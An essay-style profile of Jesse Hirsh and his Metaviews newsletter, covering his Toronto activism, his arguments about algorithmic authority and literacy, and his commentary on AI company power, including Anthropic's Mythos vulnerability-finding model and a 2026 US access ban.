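# Jesse Hirsh's Metaviews commentary on AI, automation and power

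## Jesse Hirsh and the Metaviews newsletter

Jesse Hirsh is a Canadian technology commentator, researcher and broadcaster who publishes *Metaviews: Future of Authority*, a free newsletter on Substack. Its subject is authority, meaning the accepted power to decide or to be believed. Hirsh asks whether machines can hold this power, as people and institutions do, now that software makes more of the decisions that affect people's lives. He spent many years in Toronto, first as an internet activist and later as a broadcaster and consultant, and now writes from a farm in Eastern Ontario.

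The newsletter covers farming, war, Canadian politics and the media as well as artificial intelligence (AI). On AI, Hirsh writes mainly about how algorithms come to direct people, how AI companies gain power, what automation does to work and how a democracy might govern the technology. Some of these themes go back to the 1990s, well before the AI systems he now writes about.

### Internet activism in Toronto

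Hirsh was in the news at the age of 20 because of an earlier newsletter, *The Anarchives*, which attacked big business and the mass media. He sent it from University of Toronto email accounts belonging to his stepbrother and a friend. Police arrested Hirsh and charged him with unauthorised use of a computer, which carried up to ten years in prison, according to Times Higher Education's *Terminal anarchist subjected to strip-search* (1995). Both account holders had agreed to the arrangement, but only the university had the right to grant access. The friend at first denied knowing Hirsh. When she admitted giving permission, the police dropped the charges and told Hirsh to pay the university CAN$400 for the computer time. Hirsh told the paper he had thought the case was about free speech, but in practice it depended on who owned the system.

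From about 1995 Hirsh also helped build TAO Communications, a Toronto group that ran internet services for activists. He described it in a June 2000 talk at an Amsterdam conference, which he reposted that December (Hirsh (2000), in *The Battle of the Three Letter Acronyms*). TAO used donated labour, hardware and bandwidth, along with free software, to provide activist groups with email lists, websites, chat and databases. Instead of paying for access, members took on rights and responsibilities towards the network, which the workers ran.

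Accounts of Hirsh's role differ slightly. Rea McNamara, writing in *This Magazine* in 2010, credited Hirsh with founding both the anarchist news service A-Infos and OAT, a Toronto technology collective. The University of Victoria's library, which holds Hirsh's pamphlet *Thoughts on Hacktivism Post-Y2K* (2000), describes TAO as a project of OAT. Hirsh claimed less in the Amsterdam talk, crediting TAO as a group with helping to establish A-Infos. The safest description of his role in TAO is that he "helped build" it, the wording of a contributor's note from 2000.

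Several of the newsletter's later concerns, above all ownership, already appear in these texts. In Amsterdam, Hirsh argued that talk of the internet as a place of boundless freedom hid its material basis, a telecommunications industry that was rapidly merging. He developed the point in "The Media Cluster", a chapter in the 2000 Canadian collection *ecommerce vs ecommons* by Mosco, Clement and colleagues. The chapter draws on Harold Innis, the Canadian economic historian who studied how empires formed "monopolies of knowledge". Hirsh took from Innis the idea that every push towards decentralised communication meets a pull back towards central control, and applied it to free software. The code might be free and the programmers young and radical, he wrote, but whoever controls the property still makes the rules. Much the same argument can be made today about open AI models and the companies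 that own the computers they run on.

The chapter also contains an early account of profiling. Hirsh wrote that online marketers combine surveillance with feedback until the traces a person leaves merge into a "database identity", which the seller can classify and contain.

Literacy is another theme. In the pamphlet, according to the university's summary, Hirsh argued that most people met the internet as a product they could use but not understand, and that corporations kept it that way to hold on to their power. He said hackers upset this arrangement because their hacks make people curious about how the network works. In the Amsterdam talk he said TAO's purpose was access and literacy, by which he meant literacy in social and political networks rather than in technology. He later extended this idea to newer systems, calling for "algorithmic literacy" (recognising and questioning the algorithms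 that shape what one sees) and "agentic literacy" (understanding what AI agents can do, are doing and should do).

Hirsh was an anarchist in the dial-up years, but he did not want everything to be open. In Amsterdam, he complained that activists were overwhelmed by unfiltered information while the corporate media carefully selected theirs, and he called for more context and more editorial control. He largely blamed the collapse of the Media Collective, a network of Toronto artists and activists that began in 1997, on its own neglect, saying it had shared freely without building a structure to defend what it gained. The same worry about openness without structure appears in his later model of people and AI agents working together under human editorial judgment.

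Still, Hirsh's concerns have changed somewhat. *Hacking Reality*, an essay he published in 1998, treats the name "Internet" as an attempt to own and control something intangible. At the time, he was concerned with the power of companies and states. He only later asked whether a machine could itself hold authority.

### Broadcasting, teaching and the farm

Hirsh studied at the University of Toronto's McLuhan Program, named after the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. Metaviews, the organisation Hirsh founded and leads, plainly shows McLuhan's influence when it describes media as shaping what people perceive and can do, as well as carrying content. Hirsh later explained technology to general audiences in a weekly spot on the news channel CBC Newsworld and in appearances on CBC Radio. NSB's *Jesse Hirsh*, a speakers' bureau profile, also lists the Ontario public broadcaster TVO, the radio station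 CFRB and the television companies Global, Citytv and OMNI.

In Toronto, Hirsh also ran the Academy of the Impossible with Emily Pohl-Weary. *Jesse Hirsh*, a biography from the national accountants' body CPA Canada, describes it as a place for lifelong learning where people teach one another. "So let's hack reality," Hirsh told the journalist Antonia Zerbisias (2013), reusing the title of the 1998 essay for a friendlier purpose. Hirsh has since taken the Academy's name to the farm.

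He later took a master's degree in algorithmic media, in which software selects, ranks or produces what people see. McMaster University's *Jesse Hirsh* page lists him among the contract and sessional teachers of its Master of Public Policy program. His academic work is secondary, and most of what he has published on AI is commentary for a general audience.

### The publications in order

The name Metaviews is older than the current newsletter. The archive on the organisation's website, Metaviews' *Intelligence*, includes pieces from 2015 and 2016, such as essays on media executives and Uber. Some of these pieces were recovered from platforms that have closed. According to Hirsh's chronology in Eco Punks Gazette's *Issue 45*, a daily newsletter ran from 2019 to 2022.

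The *Eco Punks Gazette* came next. It belonged to Eco Punks, an agency Hirsh co-founded, and some issues had co-authors, including Jeanette Herrle and Sherida Ryan. The earliest issue in its *AI* listing is issue 22, dated 16 January 2024, so the Gazette probably began in 2023. Its archive ends with issue 48, dated 15 January 2025.

By then Hirsh had moved his main effort to Substack. On 27 October 2024 he told Gazette readers that Metaviews was back there, and that "the lens of authority" would replace its earlier, more open-ended approach. The founding essay, *Contemplating the Future of Authority*, lists eight subjects, starting with whether machines can hold authority and including the decline of expertise, surveillance, corporate accountability and direct digital democracy. AI was thus one way to approach a broader question about legitimacy, and the newsletter still covers many other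 topics.

The podcast, *Metaviews to the Future*, returned in January 2025, and Ghost's *Jesse Hirsh* page, which lists his blog posts, dates the announcement to 10 January. By the end of the month Hirsh had reached episode 36, Metaviews' *Paulie and Heat* (2025), and said he had recorded 20 episodes in about a fortnight to work out the technical problems. He called the podcast experimental, a warm-up for the more polished *Red Tory* podcast he was planning with Alan Gregg. The format had settled by May. Hirsh opens Metaviews' episode *66* (2025) with the news, partly to promote that day's newsletter, and then asks the guests what they see coming. A third season of Metaviews began in July 2025.

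*Pressure Systems*, the newest publication, is a monitoring report that Metaviews' *Start Here* guide describes as a "live recurring intelligence product". It follows outside sources for signs of structural pressure and opens with a short summary of the news. In the summary for the 30 April 2026 edition, *Algorithmic Authority and Epistemic Fracture* (2026), Metaviews asserts that algorithmic governance and platform consolidation are displacing the authority of institutions. Metaviews published *Platform Courts, Vibe Warfare, and Digital Defense* (2026) the following month, in the same compressed style. On 29 April, the Metaviews front page listed articles from *Foreign Policy*, ProPublica, Bellingcat and others, on subjects as different as helium supplies and an AI surveillance tower in California. Metaviews adds the claim that these outlets' stories belong together, but readers have to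 open the articles to find evidence for it.

### Reading the newsletter

In issue *263*, which appeared between November 2025 and January 2026, Hirsh tells readers what to expect from Metaviews, which he calls "an art project as much as it is analysis". He sees the artist as an antenna that picks up a pattern before it hardens into policy or catastrophe. He says he isn't forecasting, and that he wants readers to understand rather than agree. According to the website, some pieces in the archive began as professional analysis for decision-makers, and others are deliberate provocations.

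This affects how readers should test the commentary. When Hirsh declares some institution dead, he may be meaning to start an argument, so it would be a mistake to grade the statement like a forecast with a date and a probability. But when he says that a company has done something, or that one thing causes another, the claim needs the same support as any other, whatever the label. Hirsh seems to accept this, since he gives an email address for challenges and corrections and writes that authority nobody can question is not worth defending.

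In issue 263 he also presents the farm as a test of ideas, because on a farm systems either work or they don't. This is an attractive corrective to abstract thinking, but it is weak as a method, since he describes no trial or result in the issue. A person can learn a good deal about failing infrastructure from keeping goats, but less about how a language model should fit into a hospital.

The newsletter is intended for radicals, policy specialists, journalists and insiders who have lost faith in their own institutions. Some of them argue in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Readers apply by email to join the chat. The size of the readership is unclear. The *Metaviews* page on Reletter, a newsletter directory, confirms that the issues are free but shows no subscriber figure. The twelve issues that Hirsh published between 16 June and 4 July 2025 drew between 4 and 13 likes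 each. Likes undercount readers, perhaps badly, since most people who open an email never press a button, but these figures suggest a small and loyal circle. Judging by the issue numbers in the *Hacking* section of his Substack, Hirsh then slowed to about two issues a week, reaching number 302 on 23 April 2026.

### Language models and the byline

In April 2026 a reader named Judy wrote that she had not followed the previous day's argument about a new AI model. Hirsh tried again in Metaviews issue *298* (2026) and introduced the second attempt with the line "We'll employ an LLM model with rougher edges for this issue". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

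Taken literally, the line discloses that a model wrote the issue or helped to write it, and "rougher" hints that a smoother model had worked on others. The line may also be partly a joke, with Hirsh as the rough-edged model. The opening paragraph contains swearing, and the issue has slips that language models rarely make, such as "posses" for "possess" and a doubled "at". If a model did take part, it's unclear whether it supplied a draft or only tidied one. The line is good evidence that Hirsh is comfortable with the idea of machine-assisted writing, but it only weakly indicates who wrote any given sentence in that issue or the other three hundred.

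Hirsh signs the newsletter and asks readers to argue with it, so it is fair to hold him to its arguments whatever tools he used to write it. Single phrases are less reliable evidence of his views, and so is the prose style as a guide to what he privately believes. A position is more likely to be Hirsh's own if he repeats it across issues, says it in a podcast, or held it in 2000, when no language model could have written it for him. The Start Here guide names no writer for *Pressure Systems*, so its summaries are best credited to Metaviews.

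The podcasts are also an imperfect check, because their transcripts convey the speaker's ideas but may not give the exact words. In episode 36, Hirsh spells out a web address so that the AI transcribing the show might get it right. The published transcript still misspells his surname throughout and once renders Metaviews as "MetaFuse".

### Paid work on AI

Hirsh earns money from the subject he writes about. He owns Metaviews Media Management Ltd., a research and consulting company, and has served as "futurist in residence" at the advertising agency FCB/SIX, according to CPA Canada. Metaviews' services include intelligence briefings, strategic foresight and "agentic systems" (work with AI agents). Hirsh also sells talks on AI governance through his 2026 speaking site, including one that helps leaders choose which decisions to leave to humans. Past audiences include Health Canada and Canada's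 workers' compensation boards.

Hirsh's paid talks clearly overlap with the newsletter. In issue 298 he calls agentic literacy essential for any credible leader, and leaders pay for his talks. A speaker on AI governance does better when AI seems urgent and poorly understood, but advice still seems useful. His tone also shifts with the audience. In the podcast he speaks of fascism and promises to be more "explicitly radical", while his talk on AI and authority in the NSB catalogue covers innovation and efficiency as well as lost jobs and biased algorithms. Hirsh's own biography, *Jesse Hirsh*, promises clients that every talk is customised to their needs.

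None of this shows that the arguments are wrong or insincere. Hirsh began to distrust concentrated technological power in years when he was giving network services away, and the newsletter is free to read. His commercial interest matters most for his claims about urgency and the value of literacy, because there he recommends something close to what he sells.

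## How algorithms gain authority over people

Hirsh developed most of this argument in 2016, the year he wrote a master's thesis on the rise and regulation of algorithmic media. He did the degree at Ryerson University in Toronto (now Toronto Metropolitan University), according to his author's note at ITBusiness.ca, a Canadian technology news site that ran his columns. When the note appeared, he was also studying "cognitive computing", a term for AI that IBM promoted heavily, at the IBM Canada Innovation Space.

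The fullest public version of this research is a series of eight essays that Metaviews (2016) published in December of that year. The essays mostly review other people's studies, and Hirsh's contribution is to connect them. He defines an algorithm as a recipe for calculating, processing or sorting data, a definition broad enough to cover a search ranking, a credit score and the rules of a digital currency. He compares the spread of algorithms to smoking, which people took up long before they understood the harm.

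In the newsletter's founding essay, Hirsh describes AI as increasingly responsible for critical decisions, from legal rulings to jobs, and asks whether people can trust it with authority over human lives. Under the heading "Who Watches the Watchers?" he asks whether surveillance strengthens legitimate authority or undermines it. He answers neither question there, and the reasoning that might answer them is mostly in the older work. Hirsh has since used the word "algorithm" in the titles of issue 183, *The Algorithm Does Not Exist* (20 May 2025), and issue 197, *The Artist vs The Algorithm* (three weeks later).

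### The news feed, step by step

Hirsh's 2016 essays contain a step-by-step argument, though he doesn't lay it out that way. Platforms collect data about people, and software uses the data to rank or judge. People and institutions come to rely on the results, and this reliance gives the software authority. Hirsh uses the Facebook news feed as an example throughout the series.

The feed starts with users' posts and reactions, which keep the site going. In Metaviews' *Are Algorithms Institutions?* (2016), Hirsh describes this activity as unpaid labour. Its by-product is personal data, which he calls the main commodity that companies like Facebook sell to advertisers and data brokers. Facebook mostly keeps the data and charges advertisers for access to chosen audiences, so "sell" is a little loose, but the company still earns its money from what it knows about its users.

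Facebook's software selects which posts each user sees, using criteria chosen by the company's engineers. Hirsh therefore thinks the feed reflects the engineers' beliefs as well as the company's commercial interests, although many people take it for neutral mathematics. The selection is also hard to check. Hirsh writes in Metaviews' *Why Democratic Publics Matter in the Age of Algorithms* (2016) that newspapers and broadcasters were few and easy to observe, but each news feed is a "privatized public" with a population of one. Two Facebook users can't easily compare what their feeds left out, or argue about a shared front page as readers of the same newspaper can.

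People come to rely on the feed because there is too much to read and the feed sorts it for them. They also learn which posts get attention and write more posts like those. Journalists who find stories through trending topics give up slower ways of finding them, and news companies cover what is already popular. When enough people talk about a topic, it trends, which leads more people to talk about it.

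Algorithmic feeds now largely determine what counts as news, a role people never agreed to give them. Hirsh writes that algorithms "reinforce their authority and institutional power as we use them". He sees a loop in which algorithms make publishing easier, which adds to the flood of information and makes people more dependent on algorithms to sort it.

### Why people go along with it

Hirsh uses "automodernity" to explain part of how reliance on algorithms gives them authority over people. The term comes from the cultural theorist Robert Samuels and describes how people turn to automation in order to feel autonomous. Metaviews' *Are Algorithms Enabling Autonomous Audiences?* (2016) gives the example of the car, which makes drivers feel free, although the suburbs and long commutes that came with it leave many people unable to live without one. Users of a news feed similarly feel in charge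 because they choose whom to follow and what to share, but the platform has legal and technical control of the space.

This explains well why people don't resist, since nothing on the screen looks like an order, but it explains less well why they would believe what they see. In the same essay Hirsh warns against guessing people's politics from their use of Facebook, because they want to decide for themselves what to believe. Someone can spend hours a day on a feed and distrust most of it. Facebook then has power over that person's attention but little authority over their beliefs. The word "authority" fits a chatbot better, because a chatbot gives the user an answer to accept or reject.

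Hirsh cites two studies of how algorithms influence people. In a 2014 experiment, researchers changed the emotional tone of Facebook users' feeds, and the users' own posts shifted in the same direction. Hirsh writes in Metaviews' *The Power of Platforms and the Biases of Algorithms* (2016) that this "clearly demonstrates" the platforms' power, but the shift was tiny. The experiment is better evidence for another point he makes, that Facebook constantly tests things on its users and they have a right to know how. The other study, by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015), found that biased search rankings could move the preferences of undecided voters. This is closer to authority, because people apparently took a high ranking as a reason to believe. But the experimenters built the biased rankings themselves, so the study showed only that a search engine could influence an election, not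 that any had done so.

### Did anybody grant the authority?

The writer Clay Shirky popularised the phrase "algorithmic authority" in 2009 to describe the trust people place in services such as Google and Wikipedia. In Metaviews' *Algorithmic Authority: Netflix, Uber, and Bitcoin* (2016), Hirsh says Shirky was describing trust that was visible and consensual, and that feeds have since brought a more pervasive kind that people hardly notice. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, he adds that people who can't see a risk don't recognise their own vulnerability.

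Hirsh says algorithms have "unaccountable authority", but he also says that "we invest" them with it. So in his account, people give algorithms this authority simply by using the service, but without informed consent or any way to hold the algorithm to account. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that nobody granted the authority at all.

In Hirsh's examples, people come to follow algorithms in different ways. Netflix makes its catalogue hard to browse and puts its recommendations up front, so viewers drift into depending on them. Uber drivers know that an app is directing them, and they follow it because they need the income. People who use Bitcoin, a digital currency that runs without a central bank, often choose it because of the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Authority*, Lustig and Nardi (2015) interviewed and surveyed Bitcoin users and found that they preferred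 algorithmic authority to that of conventional institutions. The paper defines algorithmic authority as the "legitimate power" of algorithms to direct people's actions and to affect which information counts as true. Hirsh says that people trust Bitcoin because of its openness.

The right remedy depends on these differences. A Netflix viewer might choose differently after learning how recommendations work. An Uber driver who understands the app perfectly still has to follow it, and would gain more from bargaining power or a right of appeal. Hirsh comes close to this point in *The United States of Uber* when he complains that people look at the user experience and ignore the systemic effects.

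### AI as an arbiter

Hirsh is more convincing about institutions' own reasons for deferring to software. He wrote Metaviews' *The Future of Authority and the Automation of Law* (2017) ahead of a symposium held by the Supreme Court of Canada. The paper describes a shift from "institutional authority", which comes with a senior post, to "cognitive authority", which comes from holding people's attention. Courts lose authority in this shift because they are slow and follow due process, while the "court of public opinion" on social media is fast and emotional. Hirsh thinks courts and lawyers turn to automation partly to catch up.

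Most of his examples are start-ups. Loom Analytics, a Toronto company, had lawyers enter decades of cases from three provinces into its system, aiming to cut five hours of legal research to five minutes. It could also profile a judge from past rulings and citations, so a lawyer could tailor an argument to them the night before a hearing. Legalist, a Silicon Valley fund, paid for commercial lawsuits that its algorithm predicted would succeed.

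Legalist is the best illustration of AI as an arbiter, although Hirsh doesn't single it out. The algorithm has no legal authority, and a human judge still decides every case that reaches court. But a plaintiff who can't afford to sue without the fund may never reach court if the predicted odds are poor, and then has no ruling to appeal. Hirsh asks a related question about how free regulators and judges are to see a dispute differently once software has predicted its outcome.

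The essay gives no evidence of how algorithms gain authority over people. Hirsh cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into algorithms that help American officials decide on parole, and reports that it found them "racist and classist". That finding is about the scores the algorithms produce. Showing that the scores have authority would also require evidence of how often officials follow them and what happens to officials who don't.

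Hirsh also moves between two views of whether algorithms themselves hold authority, without choosing one. In the 2016 series he says that algorithms often serve the agendas of the companies that run them, and that "the algorithm, and by extension the platform" controls the communities people build online. On this view, authority belongs to whoever owns the algorithm. But he also adopts the media scholar Philip Napoli's idea that algorithms are themselves institutions, since they set rules and shape behaviour as a court or a school does. The uncertainty carries over into his interviews. The summary of his conversation on the podcast *Turtles All the Way* presents the question of "who or what" creates the systems we live by as crucial throughout, and his website lists authority and platform power among the subjects of a 55-minute interview on *Chatter That Matters* on 16 April 2026.

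### Surveillance and privacy

Automated judgment needs data, which is why all of these essays discuss surveillance. "In a surveillance society, we're all outlaws," Hirsh writes in the 2017 essay. Everybody speeds, makes a mistake on a tax return or says something in anger. Most of these lapses used to pass unnoticed, but cameras and sensors can now record them permanently, and software can act on the record without anyone deciding that a particular person deserves attention. "All" is an exaggeration, but the mechanism is plausible, and complete enforcement can make rules harsh that were tolerable when enforcement was patchy.

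Surveillance can also change what people do before any judgment takes place. Hirsh cites research by Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) suggesting that people who know about government surveillance say less online to avoid suspicion. This challenges the hope that knowledge will set people free. Hirsh notes that people who don't know about the surveillance speak more freely, but the state still watches them.

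### Literacy as a remedy

Hirsh bases his case for algorithmic literacy on his account of the news feed. He argues that people who don't know how algorithmic media work can't really choose what they consume. In the 2017 essay he also rejects the "myth of the digital native", the belief that young people understand technology by instinct. He thinks they need teaching like everyone else, and he wants people of every age to have time and resources for learning.

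One objection to relying on literacy is that it puts the burden on individuals, who usually can't inspect the system and often can't refuse it. *Beyond transparency*, a recent paper on algorithms in government, opens with a policy that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. A student may understand how such a tool works and still have no way to examine it or opt out, so the most they can do is post less.

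Research on algorithmic literacy doesn't yet settle how much it helps. *What do we know about algorithmic literacy?* (Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum, 2025) reviews the field and finds great diversity in how researchers theorise and measure people's understanding of algorithms, partly because the algorithms are opaque. One study may test whether people know that a feed is filtered and another whether they can do anything about it, so the results are hard to combine. Media and Learning's *Unpacking Algorithm Literacy* supports teaching the subject widely, but expresses doubt that enough people feel able to use what they know. It also notes that highly media-literate people manipulate algorithms to spread falsehoods by organising others to comment and share.

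Hirsh comes closest to addressing the burden of understanding algorithms in the last essay of the 2016 series, Metaviews' *Algorithmic Transparency* (2016). He cites a focus group of 50 people from the news media and academia, which suggested that ordinary users could be overwhelmed by information about algorithms. He doesn't expect individuals to carry the whole burden. Experts would help people make sense of algorithms, just as lawyers help citizens with the law, which every citizen should still have access to. He suggests a government agency that specialises in understanding algorithms and could support laws requiring companies to explain what theirs do. If governments won't act, internet users could fund their own agency.

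The comparison with law has a weakness, though. As Hirsh himself writes in the 2017 essay, "The tragedy is that most people don't have access to lawyers." A society that needs experts to interpret its algorithms could end up with the same inequality. *Beyond transparency* makes a more general version of this criticism. It examines two common remedies: opening systems to inspection, and giving people "counterfactual" explanations of what would have had to be different for them to get another result. The paper argues that both promise to empower individuals but leave the public dependent in new ways. It proposes that governments justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand and against standards set through politics.

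In 2017 Hirsh himself called for a "right to explanation", which would let anyone judged by an algorithm learn how it reached the decision. That is an individual remedy, and open to the same criticism. But he also wanted to know who designed and programmed the algorithm and where its training data came from. Those questions are about responsibility, and a journalist or legislator could pursue them on behalf of everyone affected.

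Agentic literacy, a term from issue 298 of Metaviews, extends the idea to AI agents. Understanding what agents can do takes technical knowledge. Finding out what they are doing requires access to information such as logs of their actions, which the organisation running them may have but outsiders usually don't. Deciding what they should be doing is a question of values that technical skill can't answer.

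Hirsh's emphasis on leaders partly answers the burden objection. Leaders can often inspect an agent's work, restrict what it may do or decline to use it, so knowledge is more useful to them than to someone scrolling a feed. But knowledge alone does little for a job applicant whom an agent has screened out. The applicant still depends on the employer to look into the decision, and the employer may have bought the agent to avoid doing so.

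## The power of AI companies and the debate over AI risk

An employer who hands decisions to an AI agent usually depends on the company that built the model. In January 2025 Hirsh thought these companies might run out of money, but by April 2026 he thought one of them, Anthropic, had gained a power that states had largely kept to themselves.

### From hype to power

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the year Hirsh's daily newsletter ended. The Eco Punks Gazette lists twelve issues from 2024 under AI, seven of them from January and February. They include a winter report on AI, an issue on a language model called Latimer.AI, and *The Slow Down Issue*, subtitled "Gumming up the Gears of Effective Accelerationism". Effective accelerationism is a movement that wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. Hirsh's *Politics* listing includes another issue, *The Nerd Reich's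 Victory*, dated 7 November 2024, two days after Donald Trump won the US election. The titles show only which topics he was following, but a podcast from January 2025 includes some of his views.

In that Metaviews episode with the author Chris Hood, Hirsh said AI had reached a substantial level but had "never kept up with its promises". He wondered what would come of this "debt of expectations". Hood predicted that the AI bubble might burst within the year. Hirsh was less sure. He said Anthropic and OpenAI were spending billions at an unsustainable pace. But he worried that they would keep announcing new targets, and that military or public spending would become "the next sucker".

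He was right to hesitate. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $19 billion to $30 billion in a single month. Growing sales don't show that a company covers its costs, so it was still unclear whether there was a bubble. Hirsh later attributed the growth to AI that writes software, which he had not mentioned in the conversation with Hood.

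By April 2026 Hirsh was reporting that many people took this growth as a sign that there might be no bubble, though he did not quite endorse that view. Two weeks later, Metaviews' *The Signal* (2026), a selection of outside articles, opened with one about what to do if the bubble bursts. The next described an AI tool that Trump officials had built to speed up deregulation.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

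Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos can read a large body of software, work out what it does and find flaws that attackers could exploit. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) compares it to an intern who can check everything at once and remember all of it. Anthropic said the model had already found many flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic therefore did not release the model to the public and set up Project Glasswing, in which other large technology companies use it to repair their systems.

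Hirsh wrote about the project on 8 April in issue 297, *Hormuz Closes, Mythos Opens*, and returned to it the next day in issue 298, *Understanding What's Happening*. Intelligence agencies, he writes, have long spied by exploiting software flaws that nobody else knows about, and now a company can find such flaws in bulk. The company briefs governments and large firms first, warning them of an unprecedented cybersecurity crisis, and Hirsh expects it to price the model too high for criminals to afford. In his account, the state then treats the company as a threat because a power the state used to hold is now in the hands of a private company that will sell to any paying customer.

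This is how Hirsh makes sense of US defence secretary Pete Hegseth's earlier attack on Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Hirsh doesn't defend Hegseth, but he says the attack begins to "seem logical". His reasoning may explain why the quarrel mattered so much to the state, but not how it began, because it was already under way when Anthropic announced Mythos.

Hirsh's point about spies is a good one, although the agencies were never the only ones finding secret flaws. Criminals and independent researchers find them too, and Hirsh accordingly writes "relatively exclusive". He also sees that Mythos threatens the agencies because other people may learn to use the flaws and software makers may fix them. The agencies would therefore lose some of their advantage even if Glasswing worked exactly as Anthropic intended.

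The journalist Karen Hao gives a similar account in The Nerd Reich's *AI Empire and Tech's Quest for Power*. She describes a corporate empire and the US government in a tenuous alliance, each "trying to subsume the other". In Hirsh's account, governments are among the insiders with early access to Mythos, but they also feel threatened by it. Hao's account explains this better, because allies who each want the upper hand can share access and still feel threatened.

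*AI 163 Mythos Quest*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a good defence of Anthropic's decision. It argues that the company could have used the model to break into almost anything, and that a public release would probably have caused chaos. Instead, Anthropic gave defenders time to make repairs. Hirsh doesn't answer this argument in issue 298, and he assumes without evidence that other, undisclosed groups exist alongside Glasswing. But his point about power still holds. Someone had to choose which organisations could protect themselves first, and a private company did so without giving hospitals or small countries outside the project a say.

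Stratechery's *Myth and Mythos* found reasons to be sceptical of Anthropic's claim that Mythos was too dangerous to release, but also deeper concerns if the claim was true. A company can profit from a reputation for building dangerously clever products. But the software flaws that Anthropic reported at the launch make it harder to dismiss Mythos as marketing. According to *AI 163 Mythos Quest*, they affected every major operating system and browser, and Hirsh writes that some had existed for decades. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but the software's makers could check each flaw.

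### Hirsh's forecasts

Hirsh says he isn't forecasting in the newsletter, but in issue 298 he predicted that OpenAI would follow with a comparable model within a few weeks at the latest, and that Chinese companies would claim the same power "in a month or two".

Hirsh's forecast about OpenAI is hard to judge because he doesn't say what a rival model would have to do to fulfill it. A new model could arrive within weeks and still find far fewer flaws than Mythos. He is clearer about his reasoning, which was that Anthropic was using its lead to brief powerful people, while OpenAI would release whatever it had as soon as it could. If he was right about the timing, the companies in Glasswing had only a few weeks' head start on their repairs.

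Chinese companies were gaining ground. By spring 2026 their models handled about 30% of the world's AI workloads, up from 1% in late 2024. But usage share doesn't measure how well a model finds software flaws, since customers may choose it for its low price. The figure makes Hirsh's forecast more plausible but doesn't confirm his timetable. He also made his forecast easier to meet by writing "claim", because a company can claim a power well before it has it.

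He also expected the price of Mythos to be "ridiculously high". If a serious search for flaws cost $100,000, few individuals could pay, but a government or a large criminal group could. Price alone would have been a poor defence, and in April the main one was Anthropic's refusal to sell the model to most people. This supports Hirsh's larger argument about authority, because a list of approved partners, unlike a price, requires somebody to decide who deserves trust.

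### Is control irrelevant?

In the same issue Hirsh writes that AI companies' tools are changing so rapidly that "the concept of control is arguably irrelevant". Two months later, in June, the Trump administration issued an order that no foreign national could use Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, according to the essay *The Strait, the Kill Switch, and the Aging Muscle*. The ban applied even to the company's own foreign-born staff. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals, so everyone lost access. Both models returned on 1 July.

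For the rest of June, a government kept two of the most capable AI systems in the world out of use. It could do this because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls and has to obey US law. The same order would have had little effect on a model if people had already downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The essay compares the order to the closing of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. In both cases, whoever controls the chokepoint can stop the traffic. Hirsh also links the two, calling the strait the "material manifestation" of a new regime whose digital side appears in software. But a blockade is a strong form of control, so his comparison counts against his remark.

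The remark is more defensible if "control" means governing the technology steadily. Washington could stop the models, but they were back within weeks, and stopping a model once does not establish rules for when to do so. A few lines later, Hirsh says more cautiously that it is hard to tell whether control is possible. He recommends agentic literacy for leaders in this position.

Shortly before the order, Metaviews had described almost the opposite situation. In the summary of *Dismantled Rules, Corporate IPOs, and Exported Biometrics* (2026), the 2 June edition of *Pressure Systems*, Metaviews blames a "vacuum left by dismantled federal oversight" for faster corporate consolidation through record share offerings, while AI agents spread without safety guardrails. It calls the result "algorithmic enclosure", in which private systems replace public regulation.

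Some of the articles in that edition support the summary. *Wired* reported that Trump had cancelled an executive order to regulate AI, and that Anthropic had filed for what could be the largest share offering ever. Other articles complicate the summary. Florida was suing OpenAI over safety, and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, was planning to install US-designed supercomputers in India as a model for governments that want to own their AI hardware. A share offering also doesn't consolidate an industry by itself. It gives a company money to outspend or buy its rivals, but a listed company has to publish its accounts. Anthropic had filed confidentially, so outsiders still had to wait for its figures. After the June order, "vacuum" was the wrong word for federal policy, because the administration had dropped one set of rules and then intervened more abruptly than most regulators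 would.

In its 11 June edition, Metaviews (2026) says that Elon Musk's posts and Grok, the AI model made by his company xAI, were accelerating far-right mobilisation and the spread of deepfakes in Belfast and Canada. Musk owns both the platform he posts on and the model, so this is a clear example of one person's concentrated control over media. But Metaviews goes further and says that the two turn "algorithmic engagement into street violence". The articles it lists cover the riots and the accusations that Grok broke Canadian privacy law. To support the causal claim, it would need evidence of what the rioters saw online and whether it moved them to act.

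### Access without ownership

Hirsh becomes hopeful towards the end of Issue 298. He writes that "the means of production have never been more accessible, or vulnerable", using Marx's term for the tools and materials people need to produce things. He says AI has made it remarkably easy to create software. He also finds it paradoxical that companies use AI models to control populations, when the language in those models carries a long history of resistance and freedom that people could use for other purposes.

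This is compatible with a company deciding who may use Mythos if access and ownership are separate. Someone with no training can now make a working program, and Metaviews' *The Future of Storytelling* (2025), a podcast with the broadcaster Erich Archer, presents generative AI as a way for anyone to become a creator. But most users rent the tool. Its owner can raise the price, change the model or cut them off, and a government can order the owner to do so. Hirsh made a similar point about free software in 2000, when he wrote that whoever controls the property makes the rules. By that standard, AI has let people use the means of production without owning them, a difference that mattered to Anthropic's customers in June.

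Open models reduce this dependence, since nobody can take back a copy that a user has already downloaded. But the developer still decides how to train a model and whether to release it, and the largest models need computers that few people own.

Copyright involves a similar conflict. Hirsh titled issue 212, on 3 July 2025, "Can AI Kill Copyright?" Issue 206, two weeks earlier, was *Pervasive Asymmetry*, subtitled "How Inequality Became the Infrastructure of Authority". Dorrell reports in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers* that creators have brought more than 50 copyright cases in the US against technology firms that used their work without permission. Weaker copyright would let amateur film-makers borrow more freely. It would also let AI companies train on people's work without paying them, and the companies are far better placed to profit from the change.

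### Existential risk and AI safety

Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced systems cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Hirsh is not known to have directly addressed this risk, AI safety research or calls to pause AI development.

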